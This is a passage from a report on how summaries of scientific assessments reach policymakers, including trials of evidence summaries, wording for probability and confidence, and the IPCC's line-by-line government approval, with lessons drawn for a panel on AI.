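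A table helped readers a great deal in one trial and not at all in the other, and time may be one reason. The Cochrane staff first saw the review at the meeting, whereas the Kenyan panel had it for a month and so had less need for a summary. The Kenyan panel also received the extra layers on top of the full review, which made the pack longer. Only a quarter of the Kenyan participants could calculate a simple ratio of two risks, and summarizing the same numbers may not remove that difficulty. If time is the main reason, summaries will help ministers and busy advisers most and analysts least, but no trial seems to have compared those groups directly.

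### Mistakes in summaries of the summary trials

Petkovic and colleagues concluded from their six trials that summaries "may be easier to understand" than complete reviews. This conclusion rests mainly on how easy participants said the texts were, but a policymaker who read only that line would probably take it to mean that people understood more.

In the Kenyan trial, Opiyo and colleagues found that people with a summary had lower odds of answering correctly (odds ratios of 0.59 and 0.66), but Petkovic and colleagues mistakenly wrote that the odds were higher. Petkovic and colleagues also reported a slight improvement among policymakers, which Opiyo and colleagues had found in a subgroup. But the list of participants includes only four people with a national or provincial role in the health ministries, and the estimates for policymakers were uncertain enough to be compatible with both harm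 and a large benefit.

Another error began in the Kenyan paper. Opiyo and colleagues wrote in the text that 51 per cent of participants found full reviews easier to read than summary tables, but their results table gives 51 per cent as the share who found full reviews more difficult. Petkovic and colleagues copied the version in the text. Rosenbaum and colleagues swapped the sizes of the two groups in their abstract.

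These researchers specialise in presenting evidence clearly and had peer reviewers, but their papers still contain errors that anyone can find by comparing the short version with the long one. Similar errors presumably occur in assessments, where many more people edit the summary. Before publication, a panel could have someone who did not write the summary check each sentence against its chapter.

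### Whether summaries change what policymakers do

Only two of the six trials in Petkovic and colleagues' review measured use in decisions, and both relied on what participants said. In the first, Brownson and colleagues sent 291 American state legislators, legislative staff and senior officials one of four short briefs on breast cancer screening. The briefs opened with either statistics or a personal story, and gave either statewide or local figures. Readers rated all four as clear and credible, with average scores above 4 out of 5.

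Legislators said they were most likely to use the brief with state statistics (4.1 out of 5) and least likely to use the one with a story and state figures (3.1). Their staff gave the opposite answer, rating the story brief 3.4 and the statistics brief 2.5. This goes against the common assumption that politicians want anecdotes and staff want data. But only 35 per cent of the people contacted responded, and they were predicting their own behaviour. The trial also didn't compare the briefs with a longer report, so it cannot show whether brevity helped.

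In the second trial, Dobbins and colleagues worked with 108 Canadian public health departments on preventing obesity in children. Some departments got access to an online library of research. Others also received seven emails, each with the title of a relevant systematic review and links to its abstract, a short summary and the full text. A third group had the emails and the help of a full-time specialist in applying research. The departments that got only the library and emails increased the number of relevant programmes and policies they ran by an average of 1.67, but did not report paying more attention to research in a recent decision. The number of programmes and policies barely changed in the other two groups.

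The emails seemed to work better alone than with expert help, which is odd and a reason for caution. If the effect is real, it may have little to do with the summaries and instead come from getting research on a current problem to the people responsible for it. That would fit the evidence from Brazil and the American cities, where delivery and existing routines mattered more than the text.

*The effectiveness of interventions to disseminate the results*, another systematic review, covers five studies of summary formats for health professionals. All five aimed to improve understanding, so they could not establish the effect on use. Testing use is also hard because policymakers are difficult to recruit. Petkovic and colleagues mention one trial whose organisers abandoned it after recruiting 15 per cent of the people they needed.

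### What readers took from a three-page brief

*What Difference does a Policy Brief Make?* (Beynon, Chapoy and colleagues, 2012) is the most detailed study of what happens after someone reads a short text. In it, 807 volunteers from around the world, most of them working for aid organisations, universities or governments, agreed to read a policy brief and answer surveys. Three groups received versions of a three-page brief on the review of farming programmes described above, and a control group received a brief on another subject. Only 412 people answered the survey immediately afterwards, and 233 remained after three months.

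The brief led some readers who had no opinion to form one. Compared with the control group, the share of readers with a view on the strength of the evidence rose by 27 percentage points for bio-fortification (breeding crops to contain more nutrients) and by 17 points for home gardens. People who formed a new opinion rated the evidence at about 2 on a four-point scale, close to the brief's message. Readers who already had an opinion lowered their ratings only from 2.7 to 2.4 for bio-fortification and from 2.9 to 2.6 for home gardens. Overall, Beynon and colleagues could not distinguish the change in readers' ratings from the change in the control group's.

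For AI, this suggests that short summaries will influence readers most on questions that are new to them. An official who has never considered how to test an AI system for dangerous abilities may form a first opinion from a three-page summary, while one with firm views on AI and jobs probably won't change them. Mistakes in the summary would also do the most damage on new questions, where readers are least able to catch them.

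Some of Beynon's readers, when asked for the brief's main point in their own words, wrote that bio-fortification was a proven solution, although the brief described it as promising but unproven. One reader gave the brief's opening sentence as the answer and may not have read any further. The readers were volunteers, and 80 per cent had a master's degree or a doctorate.

Only 26 of the 99 people who said they intended to read the full report had done so a week later. In the same week, 74 of the 138 people who meant to send the brief to someone else did so. The brief therefore reaches more people than the full report, and many of its readers will never see the report's qualifications.

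One result suggests that a brief can replace further reading. After a week, people who had read the brief on farming were less likely than the control group to have looked for other research on their brief's topic. This evidence is weak because the control group's brief covered a different topic, the UN's development goals, which may have made people more curious, and because most of the difference had disappeared by three months. Still, advocates of layering tend to ignore this risk, since they assume that people who read the top layer will go on to the next.

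### Who decides what to leave out

The case for short texts rests partly on how people make decisions. Amelung and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that people take in both the exact details of a text and its gist but prefer to decide on the gist, and that experts do this even more than beginners. In one study, experienced cardiologists separated high-risk from low-risk patients better than medical students did, while using fewer pieces of information. Readers may also trust a text less when they find it hard to follow. On this view, if a panel leaves out the gist, readers will construct their own from whatever they notice rather than read more carefully. Amelung and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had yet tested how the dense style of IPCC summaries affects understanding or use.

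The IPCC's users made a similar complaint. In *The effectiveness of the IPCC communication* (2015), Painter reports interviews with 30 people, almost all of them British, from government, business, campaign groups, universities and the media. They considered the summaries for policymakers good science but poor communication. Many wanted a two-page "summary of the summary". Painter advises against building it from one headline per chapter, and would choose what policymakers need to know over what scientists find interesting. Most of the interviewees already used IPCC reports and sympathised with the organisation, so people who had given up on the reports would probably have been harsher. (Government approval is one reason why the summaries are long and hard to read.)

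Giving every chapter a headline appeals to a panel because nobody has to tell a colleague that their subject is less important. Choosing which findings to highlight is harder to defend. Before its fifth assessment, which came out in 2013 and 2014, the IPCC issued no press releases of its own, for fear that highlighting some findings over others would breach its neutrality. Its UN parent organisations wrote them instead, so people outside the panel chose the highlights. Similarly, when a panel publishes a long summary without saying what matters most in it, journalists, lobbyists and ministers' advisers choose, and few of them have read the chapters.

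This is a good argument for panels writing their own short summaries, but those summaries can still be biased. At an IPCC (2016) meeting on communication in Oslo, the organization's head of communications, Jonathan Lynn, warned that the call for simple, clear messages "can easily morph into advocacy". The choice of which finding to put first can also shape readers' impressions. The web page of the UN panel on AI describes the report's "central warning" as being that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. An official who reads only this sentence won't learn which safeguards the panel means or how strong the evidence is. The 58-page report also covers AI's uses in health and education, and a page that led with those would have given a very different first impression.

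A panel can more easily defend its choice of findings for the summary if it sets the criteria before it knows the findings. It might, for example, prioritize findings that bear on decisions governments face in the next year, and publish that rule with the summary. Critics could still object to the rule, but they would find it harder to claim that the panel picked findings to suit a conclusion.

Painter and the participants in Oslo recommend involving specialist writers and graphic designers early in the work. Painter's interviewees wanted scientists and governments to keep the final say over the text. This advice comes from experience and discussion, and no trial has tested it. It is plausible, though, because a writer who is there from the start can ask the authors which question a chapter is supposed to answer, instead of only shortening sentences at the end. Participants in Oslo also wanted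 panels to think about their readers from the beginning of a report, when they can still change what it covers.

Painter also suggests testing how well selected groups of policymakers understand the reports. As with the headline about 2025, it is more useful to ask readers what they think the text means than whether it is clear. In Rosenbaum's first trial, many people misread a table that most had found easy to use.

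## How readers understand words for probability and confidence

When a panel shortens a finding to one sentence, a single word such as "likely" often has to convey all of the uncertainty. Readers attach different numbers to such words. One person may take "likely" to mean a chance of at least 50 per cent and another at least 75 per cent, according to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*. Some organisations therefore use calibrated language, a fixed set of words for probability or confidence, each tied to a stated range or standard. Experiments suggest that defining the words helps little unless the numbers appear right beside them.

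### The IPCC's two scales

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) gave IPCC authors two scales for describing certainty. Likelihood words express a probability, while confidence words express how well the research supports a finding and have no numbers attached. The IPCC's latest physical-science report still used two measures of certainty, according to a passage that Târziu and colleagues quote.

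Authors first judge the research, even if they later state a probability. They rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, depending on the type, amount, quality and consistency of the studies, and they rate agreement as low, medium or high. They then combine the two ratings into one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. More evidence and more agreement should both raise confidence, but there is no formula, so two teams with the same ratings could choose different levels. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors give only the two ratings, without a confidence level.

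Authors who can also estimate a probability choose a likelihood word. "Likely" means 66 to 100 per cent and "very likely" means 90 to 100 per cent, so anything that is very likely is also likely. Authors may leave out the confidence level if it is high or very high. A reader who does not know this rule will miss that "likely" on its own also implies strong research. Mastrandrea and colleagues also tell authors not to write "about as likely as not" when they don't know the probability, because the phrase means 33 to 66 per cent.

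### The American intelligence standard

US intelligence analysts follow *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive usually called ICD 203, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies. The directive's seven probability ranges do not overlap, and most differ a good deal from the IPCC's.

| IPCC term | IPCC range | ICD 203 term | ICD 203 range |
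|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

Suppose a panel thinks there is an 85 per cent chance that heat waves in a region will become more frequent, and several good studies support this. An IPCC author would write, "Heat waves will likely become more frequent." An American analyst would write, "Heat waves will very likely become more frequent. We have high confidence in this judgement because several independent studies support it." The analyst needs two sentences because ODNI forbids putting a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. If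 the chance were 60 per cent, the IPCC author would write "about as likely as not" and the analyst would write "likely". An official who reads both kinds of report could easily think the IPCC author and the analyst disagreed.

The American scale is especially likely to mislead readers about unlikely disasters. Under ICD 203, an analyst who sees a 3 per cent chance of a catastrophe has to call it "almost no chance" or "remote", which most readers would take to mean that they can ignore it. Governments spend heavily to prevent accidents that are far less probable. Mastrandrea and colleagues ask authors to report improbable outcomes with severe consequences, and to give numbers where possible. Some of the AI risks under discussion are of this kind, so giving the number is much safer than using the phrase.

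### What numbers readers have in mind

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested the IPCC's likelihood words on 223 volunteers from around the University of Illinois, 60 per cent of them students. The volunteers read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report and estimated the probability each was meant to convey. Some saw only the words, some could also open the IPCC's table of definitions, and the rest saw a numerical range beside each word.

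When the sentences had no numbers, 53 per cent of readers' best estimates fell outside the IPCC's ranges. The median estimate was 86 per cent for "very likely" and 67 per cent for "likely", close to what the IPCC means, but a quarter of readers thought "very likely" meant less than 70 per cent. The IPCC uses "very unlikely" for probabilities below 10 per cent, but readers' median estimate was 33 per cent, the same as for "unlikely". Printing the ranges in the sentences reduced the share of estimates outside them to 41 per cent and the median for "very unlikely" to 17 per cent.

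Some of the trouble with "unlikely" may come from the test itself. Budescu and colleagues reversed the wording of several sentences to get enough examples, and three of the six sentences with "unlikely" or "very unlikely" contained a double negative. However, they found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same word, which is evidence against this explanation.

A much larger study followed in 2014, with almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples of the public in 17 languages. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises the results. One group could consult the IPCC's table, and the other saw the range beside each word. The figures below show the share of best estimates that fell within the IPCC's range.

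| Word | With a separate table | With numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 19% | 37% |
| Likely | 38% | 48% |
| Unlikely | 37% | 43% |
| Very unlikely | 16% | 32% |

In every sample, readers' estimates were closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended. A government that relies on the words alone may therefore think the science is less settled than it is. Putting numbers in the sentence raised the average share of correct answers from 27 to 40 per cent and roughly doubled it for the two extreme words. About two-thirds of the estimates for those words were still wrong, although the sentence gave the right answer. Some readers were presumably not paying attention. Readers' politics and beliefs about climate change also correlated with their answers, so some may have let their own opinions influence how they interpreted the words.

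Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, ran a similar test of ICD 203 with 924 members of the public, just over half of them Australian, using sentences from American intelligence reports. Participants gave the lowest and highest probabilities they thought the writer could mean, and the researchers measured how far this range overlapped with the official one. For example, a reader who thought "very unlikely" meant 1 to 15 per cent, when the official range is 5 to 20, scored 53 per cent. The average overlap was 32 per cent with words alone and 66 per cent with numbers in brackets.

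Best estimates were also more accurate than in the IPCC studies, falling within the official range 59 per cent of the time with words alone and 82 per cent with numbers. ICD 203 may be easier to understand because its ranges do not overlap and some are closer to ordinary usage. But the studies also used different sentences and readers, and none compared the two scales directly.

### Where to put the numbers

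Reports commonly define their terms in a table or a box near the front. In the experiment by Wintle and colleagues, a link to such a table raised the overlap only from 32 to 39 per cent, and a pop-up that showed the range when readers moved the mouse over the word did no better. Fewer than half of the people given the link clicked on it, although the survey had pointed it out. In the 2014 study, readers opened the IPCC's table about one time in eight. An adviser who copies one sentence into a note for a minister will leave out the table but will probably keep a number in brackets.

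The order of the word and the number may also matter. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes an experiment by Jenkins and colleagues in which people read about an outcome with a 20 per cent chance. Those who read "unlikely" or "unlikely (20% chance)" tended to pick outcomes at the end of the possible range or beyond it, as if "unlikely" meant "never". When the number came first, as in "20% chance (unlikely)", the answers were spread evenly on both sides of the correct one. Readers in the climate studies made the opposite mistake, judging unlikely events to be more probable than the authors did. The tasks differed, so both results can be right, and both are reasons to print the number.

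Writing "66–100%" also seems to work better than ">66%", according to a study that Wintle and colleagues cite. Panels can narrow the range when the evidence allows it. In the Illinois experiment, readers who saw narrower ranges also gave narrower ones, so they had noticed the extra precision.

A more radical option is to redefine the words to match how people already use them. Budescu and other colleagues derived new ranges from American participants' answers and tested them against answers from British and Australian participants. About 40 per cent of those answers fell within the new ranges, compared with 26 per cent for the IPCC's ranges. This gain was about as large as the gain from printing numbers, and Budescu recommends doing both. But people use "very likely" rather loosely, so a panel that adopted their meaning would need another term for a probability of 97 per cent. Wintle and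 colleagues raise this concern, which applies equally to very small probabilities.

### Evidence from inside government

The people in these experiments were students and members of the public. Officials read more reports and may do better, but the available accounts from intelligence agencies suggest that they struggle too. A paper from the US National Intelligence University (NIU 2024) reports that senior readers complained that assessments with a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence confused them. In 2013, a deputy director of national intelligence told analysts to separate the two in the most important products, and this became the general rule in 2015. The confusion continued, and the paper, written in 2019 but released in 2024, notes that agencies were still issuing new guidance in December 2018.

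Part of the problem is that probability and confidence are hard to tell apart. NIU gives an invented example in which analysts judge, with low confidence, that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow. NIU calls this nonsensical, since analysts with such poor evidence shouldn't be almost certain. If a probability already reflects the quality of the evidence, a confidence level can still indicate how far the probability might move when new evidence arrives, which would be valuable for AI, where that happens all the time. But the agencies never agreed on what confidence should measure, and most products seem to have ended up with "moderate".

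Wintle and colleagues cite a study in which a small group of Canadian intelligence analysts, checked against a British group, understood probability words differently from their organisations' official definitions. Between 2004 and 2011, a Canadian unit tried a simpler system that printed the chances out of ten beside each phrase, for example "very unlikely (1/10)". Its staff resisted at first because the numbers might look scientifically calculated, but they got used to the system. The official who ran the trial said it also made people pay more attention to the judgements.

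### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Panels may hesitate to print ranges for fear of looking incompetent. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested whether this fear is justified in four online experiments with 4,249 people. In one, participants read about unemployment, the number of tigers in India or global warming. Some saw a single figure, some saw the figure with a range, and others saw it with a statement that there was "some uncertainty" and the number could be somewhat higher or lower.

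The vague statement reduced trust in the figure from 4.5 to 3.5 on a seven-point scale. The range reduced it to 4.3, which was not a statistically significant drop. When van der Bles and colleagues combined all four experiments, the range did lower trust in the figure, by 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.55 for the vague statement. The range had almost no effect on trust in the people who produced the figure, and the vague statement lowered it slightly. In an experiment about immigration, supporters and opponents of immigration reacted to the uncertainty in much the same way, which suggests that ranges are fairly safe on divisive subjects too.

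The result also held outside the laboratory. In October 2019, the BBC's website showed some readers an article that gave the unemployment rate as 3.9 per cent, and others the same article with "between 3.7% and 4.1%" added. Across all versions of the article, 1,531 readers took part. Those who saw the range thought the figure was less certain, but their trust in the figure and in the statisticians was not significantly lower.

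These figures described the present, but much of what governments want to know about AI concerns the future. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports tests of both current figures and forecasts, run during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Among 10,519 people in 12 countries, showing a range around the share of older patients who needed hospital care reduced trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale and did not significantly affect trust in its source. In a second experiment with 2,309 British people, some read a forecast of 591 deaths a day for the following week, with a range of 371 to 1,081. The range did not significantly reduce trust in the forecast or the forecasters.

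Kerr and colleagues cite another study in which giving a range for future COVID-19 deaths did lower people's general trust in scientists. Their own experiments did not show that being open about uncertainty increased trust. All of these participants were members of the public, and a forecast for next week is very different from one for the next decade. The ranges also came from a single source, so the results do not show how readers respond when experts visibly disagree. Still, a panel that has already worked out a range has little reason to hide it and write only that "there is considerable uncertainty."

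### Thin evidence and conflicting experts

The trust experiments tested ranges around a number, and the experiments on probability words tested likelihood. Neither tested the IPCC's confidence scale, which has a different weakness. Since more evidence and more agreement both raise confidence, a shortage of either can produce the same label. "Medium confidence" can mean that only a few small studies have been done but nearly all experts agree on what they show, or that there are dozens of good studies but experts disagree about how to interpret them.

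An official who reads only "medium confidence" can't tell whether there are few studies or whether experts have plenty and still disagree, and the two cases call for different responses. If there are only a few studies, a government can pay for more, and one large trial may settle the question or overturn the finding. If experts disagree despite having plenty of studies, another study of the same kind probably won't settle anything. The official would do better to ask what each side expects to happen and look for measures that make sense whichever side is right.

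Mastrandrea and colleagues partly recognise this, since they want authors to print the separate ratings when evidence is limited and agreement is low. But when only one of the two is strong, they ask authors to give a confidence level or a probability if they can, and to print the ratings only if they can't. The label hides the most in these cases. The chapter should still explain the judgement, but few officials will read the chapter. ODNI handles this better in one respect. It bases confidence levels on the sources, the reasoning and the analysts' understanding of the topic, and requires analysts to point out significant differences between agencies to readers separately.

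An AI panel could reverse the IPCC's default and give both ratings for every important finding. Ordinary words would be better than "limited evidence, high agreement", which is another term readers would have to learn. For example, the report could say, "Only three small studies have tested this, but experts agree on what they show." Given the complaints from American officials, this should go in a separate sentence from any probability. It is longer than "medium confidence", but it is worth the space for the few findings that a minister is likely to see.

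## How line-by-line government approval works, what it changes and what it costs

Delegates from IPCC member governments go through each summary for policymakers (SPM) sentence by sentence, and any of them can object, so IPCC authors do not alone decide whether a summary calls something "likely". This procedure improves some passages, but it also makes summaries longer, removes some findings about groups of countries, and allows a few governments to block a text that most others support. The evidence that governments stand by what they have approved is weak, although defenders of the procedure say it gives them a stake in the science.

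### From draft to approved text

The procedure begins after the authors finish the full report and draft a summary. Governments send written comments on the summary. The authors revise it in response, then take the new version to a plenary, a meeting open to all member governments.

At the plenary, the scientists who lead the report present the summary one sentence at a time. Delegates ask for changes, the authors explain the science or suggest new wording, and the meeting moves on once nobody objects. If delegates cannot agree on a passage, the chair can send it to a contact group, a smaller meeting where interested delegates and authors work out a compromise to bring back to the plenary. Delegates do not vote, so a large majority cannot simply overrule a few governments.

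Every sentence of the summary must be consistent with the full report. This is an important protection for the authors, because a delegate cannot insert a claim that the chapters contradict. But the rule does little to stop a delegate from having a finding removed, since a summary can leave out a true statement without contradicting the report.

After approving the summary, governments accept the full report. According to an IPCC fact sheet, acceptance means that they consider the report comprehensive, objective and balanced but have not discussed it line by line. (The synthesis report, which combines the others, goes through a section-by-section procedure called adoption.) Apart from minor corrections, authors may then change the chapters only to make them consistent with the summary. If delegates change the summary, the corresponding chapter may therefore change too.

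The process takes months. *Government Influence in Information Production of International Organizations* (Bayer and Crippa, 2024), a conference draft, gives the dates for the IPCC's 2022 summary on mitigation (ways of cutting emissions). The scientists had a complete draft ready on 28 November 2021 and a revision on 16 March 2022. Delegates began work on 21 March, planned to finish on Friday 1 April, and approved the text on the night of Sunday 3 April, 18 weeks after the November draft.

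### What changes in the text

*A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) gives the most thorough count of the changes. It compares the drafts that governments received with the final versions of eight summaries, four from 2007 and four from 2013 and 2014. All eight grew, by 17 to 53 per cent. The later four grew from an average of 8,309 words to 10,518, which adds about nine minutes of reading.

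Mach and colleagues examined every change to the 2014 summary on the impacts of climate change. Of the 886 changes they counted, 598 were already in the version that authors brought to the plenary. The other 288 were made during the plenary and accounted for 46 per cent of the added length. Before the plenary, authors mainly made the text clearer, more rigorous or better explained. During it, delegates obtained more examples and more changes of emphasis, and policy relevance accounted for 15 per cent of the purposes of changes, compared with 6 per cent beforehand.

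The 2022 summary on mitigation shows a similar pattern. Bayer and Crippa scored how similar each paragraph was to its original draft, from 0 (completely different) to 1 (identical). The average score had already fallen to 0.51 after the written comments, and it ended at 0.39. Most of the rewriting seems to have happened before the delegates met. Governments could still have influenced it, because the authors had read their comments by then.

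Mach and two of her three colleagues had edited the report whose summary they were analysing. This doesn't affect the word counts, but it could affect how they classified the purpose of each change, which is a matter of judgement. Mach assigned the purposes, and Freeman, the only one who had not edited the report, checked them. None of their 11 categories was for changes that weaken a finding or protect a government's interests, so if a delegate had a sentence toned down, the change might appear under "emphasis" or "balance". They also chose a summary from one of the more cooperative sessions, so the results may be too favourable to the procedure.

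The totals also don't show what happened to the most sensitive passages. Mach and colleagues counted the words in several of them before and after approval.

| Passage | Report | Words in draft | Words in final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed warming | Physical science, 2013 | 132 | 217 |
| The apparent slowdown in warming | Physical science, 2013 | 54 | 128 |
| Total emissions and climate targets | Physical science, 2013 | 145 | 275 |
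| Global economic impacts | Impacts, 2014 | 113 | 259 |
| Box on dangerous climate change | Impacts, 2014 | 445 | 593 |
| International cooperation | Mitigation, 2014 | 677 | 233 |
| Box on dangerous climate change | Synthesis, 2014 | 156 | 0 |

Most of these passages grew, because adding a qualification or an example is often the easiest way to satisfy a delegate who dislikes a sentence. When delegates could not agree even on a longer version, the passage shrank or disappeared. The section on international cooperation lost two-thirds of its words. The same summary lost three figures and ten panels (parts of figures) that showed emissions for countries grouped by region or income. Governments were negotiating the Paris Agreement at the time, and a chart showing which group's emissions are growing fastest can strengthen one side's case.

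The full report kept its chapters on these subjects, but a minister or adviser who reads only the summary won't know that anything is missing.

Deletions were heaviest in the 2007 summary on impacts, where authors and delegates cut 47 words for every 100 they added, and in the 2014 summary on mitigation, where they cut 33. In the other six summaries they cut between 7 and 17. Both heavily cut summaries came from unusually tense sessions. Mach and colleagues point out that the tension may have caused the cuts, but that the cuts may instead have caused the tension, if the authors had rewritten so much beforehand that delegates struggled to keep up.

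### Whether approval makes summaries harder to read

According to the IPCC's fact sheet, line-by-line discussion makes statements "as direct, clear and unambiguous as possible". The headline about emissions peaking "at the latest before 2025" went through this procedure and still misled people, but that is only one sentence. Two teams have used software to score whole summaries and reached different conclusions.

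Barkemeyer, Dessai and colleagues (2016), in *Linguistic analysis of IPCC summaries for policymakers and associated coverage*, used a formula called Flesch Reading Ease, in which a higher score means an easier text:

Score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (average words per sentence) − 84.6 × (average syllables per word)

Tabloid articles about IPCC reports averaged 50 for readability, and the IPCC's summaries averaged 20. The 2014 summary on mitigation scored 6.7, the lowest of more than 1,000 texts, after losing 5.3 points between the draft and the final version. Among the eight summaries that Mach and colleagues also studied, five became harder to read and three became easier. Barkemeyer and colleagues compared these changes with accounts of each plenary in the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on UN environmental talks. The five summaries that became harder to read all came from tense sessions,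 and the other three came from cooperative ones.

Mach and colleagues applied the same formula to the same summaries and found that four became easier to read and four became harder. The teams got different results because they used different text. Readers mostly skip the bracketed section numbers in IPCC summaries, but these numbers distort the averages. Mach and colleagues removed them and all the words in figures and tables. They say that Barkemeyer and colleagues left the section numbers in and included words from figures and tables in some files but not in others.

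If that is right, the scores from Mach and colleagues are better, and the link with political tension mostly disappears. The two teams disagree about the direction of change for three of the eight summaries. On Mach and colleagues' scores, only five of the eight changed in the direction expected from the mood of the session, which is close to chance. Barkemeyer and colleagues also attribute the changes to the plenary, but they started from the draft that governments had received months earlier, so their comparison includes the summary authors' own revisions.

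The Flesch formula does not measure how well the parts of a text connect. Mach and colleagues used other software to measure this, and found that seven of the eight summaries had more explicit connections between words and ideas after approval. Adding connecting words makes sentences longer, so a text can get a worse Flesch score while becoming easier to follow.

The two teams also compared the summaries with different texts. The summaries look very hard to read next to newspapers. Mach and colleagues compared them with professionally edited summaries from the World Bank and the US National Climate Assessment, and found them similar on several measures. That comparison is fairer, though not demanding, and half of the IPCC's summaries still had clearly worse Flesch scores. The most consistent difference was the IPCC's abstract, jargon-heavy vocabulary. The one exception was the 2014 summary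 on impacts, whose authors had put more effort into language editing.

Approval seems to make summaries longer without making them consistently harder or easier to read. Neither team tested whether readers understood the texts.

### Which governments get their way

Every government has the same right to comment, but only 42 of the IPCC's 195 member countries sent written comments on the 2022 summary on mitigation. The United States, France and the United Kingdom sent the most. Bayer and Crippa found that governments whose economies depended more on oil were more likely to comment on the substance of any given paragraph. The size of this effect varied a great deal depending on which other factors they took into account, and the results for natural gas were inconsistent. They also measured only which governments tried to change the text, not whether they succeeded.

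To see who succeeded, the same two researchers compared the comments with the revised text. *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports* (Crippa and Bayer, 2026) starts from all 4,954 government comments on that summary and analyses about 3,600 that made a single point about a single passage. The summary's authors acted on 31 per cent of these, and 8 per cent led to a deletion. Because each passage cites the chapters behind it, Crippa and Bayer could also work out which authors were responsible for answering each comment.

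Authors were more likely to act on a country's comment when more of the team responsible worked at that country's universities. For example, when British academics made up 12 per cent of a team, a British comment was about nine percentage points more likely to succeed than if the team had none. This estimate allows for differences in the general quality of governments' comments and in how many changes each passage attracts. Crippa and Bayer found no clear effect for authors from ministries, companies or other international organisations, which suggests that governments were not simply giving orders to their own staff.

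Crippa and Bayer think career incentives explain this. Governments fund research and make appointments, and an academic may gain if the IPCC draws attention to topics their government wants to fund. In their survey of 225 current and former authors, two-thirds said that IPCC reports influence national research priorities. But the IPCC does not tell governments which author accepted a comment, so an author has little reason to expect a reward for accepting one.

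An experiment in the same survey did not confirm the effect. Crippa and Bayer showed 167 authors six invented statements, each with an invented government comment, and randomly varied which country the comment was attributed to. Authors were about five points less likely to accept a comment from their own government, but the difference was not statistically significant. Crippa and Bayer suggest that authors were more careful because each was deciding alone and had no full report to point to. This is possible, but they proposed the explanation after seeing the results. They also estimate that they would have needed about 400 participants to detect an effect of this size.

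Shared expertise could also explain the pattern in the real comments. A country with many specialists in energy-efficient buildings will probably have some of them on the team writing about buildings. Its ministry can ask their colleagues for help, so it may send unusually good comments on that topic, and the authors would then accept more of them on their merits. Crippa and Bayer adjust for the country and for the passage, but not for a country's particular strength in a passage's subject. Under either explanation, countries with many climate researchers have more influence over the text. Developing countries, which objected to their small role in the early IPCC, mostly have fewer of these researchers.

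The 2013 dispute over the carbon budget shows how a sensitive finding can survive line-by-line approval. The physical-science report estimated how much carbon dioxide the world could emit in total before warming was likely to pass 2 °C. Any such limit raises the question of who has used most of it and who may use the rest. Delegates discussed the passage at length, and it nearly doubled in size. The final version says that, for a better than two-in-three chance of staying under 2 °C, total emissions since the late 19th century would have to stay below about 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon, or about 790 billion after allowing for other greenhouse gases. It says that people had already emitted about 515 billion by 2011. It also gives limits for a one-in-three and a one-in-two chance, making six limits in all.

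The figures governments removed the following year concerned much the same problem, but they sorted countries into groups. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that governments are more willing to accept an alarming global number than a chart showing which countries are responsible.

### Whether governments stand by what they approved

Defenders of approval argue that a government cannot easily reject a text after agreeing to every sentence. Mach and colleagues say the process "builds joint ownership" of the science and increases its influence. Geden (2025) describes a "politically legitimized consensus" as a core function of the IPCC, and warns that using AI to write assessments could undermine that consensus even if the AI summarised the literature very well.

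This evidence is mostly testimony from insiders. Mach and colleagues counted revisions but did not test what governments did afterwards, and nobody else seems to have done so. A proper test would compare how often governments dispute findings they approved with how often they dispute similar findings they did not approve. Without such a study, there are only individual cases to go on.

Two American statements from 2007 fit reasonably well with the argument that governments stand by text they have approved. In November, American delegates had just approved the summary of that year's synthesis report, and an official at a White House (2007) briefing described it as something "that we worked on most of the week". By contrast, Harlan Watson, the chief American climate negotiator, warned journalists against taking the IPCC's work on stabilising the climate at face value, according to openDemocracy's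 *IPCC and Harlan Watson*. He objected to using the range of 25 to 40 per cent for cuts in rich countries' emissions by 2020, because it rested on too few scenarios. The range did not appear in the summary. It came from a chapter of the full report, which the United States had accepted but never approved.

Governments that approve a summary line by line may still distance themselves from it later. In October 2018, governments approved the summary of an IPCC report on 1.5 °C of warming. Two months later, at the UN climate summit in Katowice, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the summit "welcome" the report, although they did not dispute any particular sentence. The summit compromised by welcoming the report's "timely completion".

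The United States went further in January 2026, when President Donald Trump announced that it would leave the IPCC along with dozens of other international bodies. American delegates had approved the IPCC's summaries for more than 30 years, including three during Trump's first term. Any sense of ownership this created did not stop the government from deciding to leave, and it may have been limited to the officials who attended the sessions. It doesn't seem to spread to legislators, since most British MPs got the date for peak emissions wrong even though their government had approved the 2022 summary that gave it.

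Approval can even give governments an argument against acting, because a government that helps remove a finding can later point out that the summary doesn't contain it. Before and during the 2023 climate summit in Dubai, its Emirati presidency maintained that there was "no science" behind the demand to phase out fossil fuels in order to limit warming to 1.5 °C. This claim was easier to make because the IPCC's latest report on mitigation mentioned such a phase-out only once, in passing. Oil-producing countries had worked to keep that language out during the approval of the IPCC's reports.

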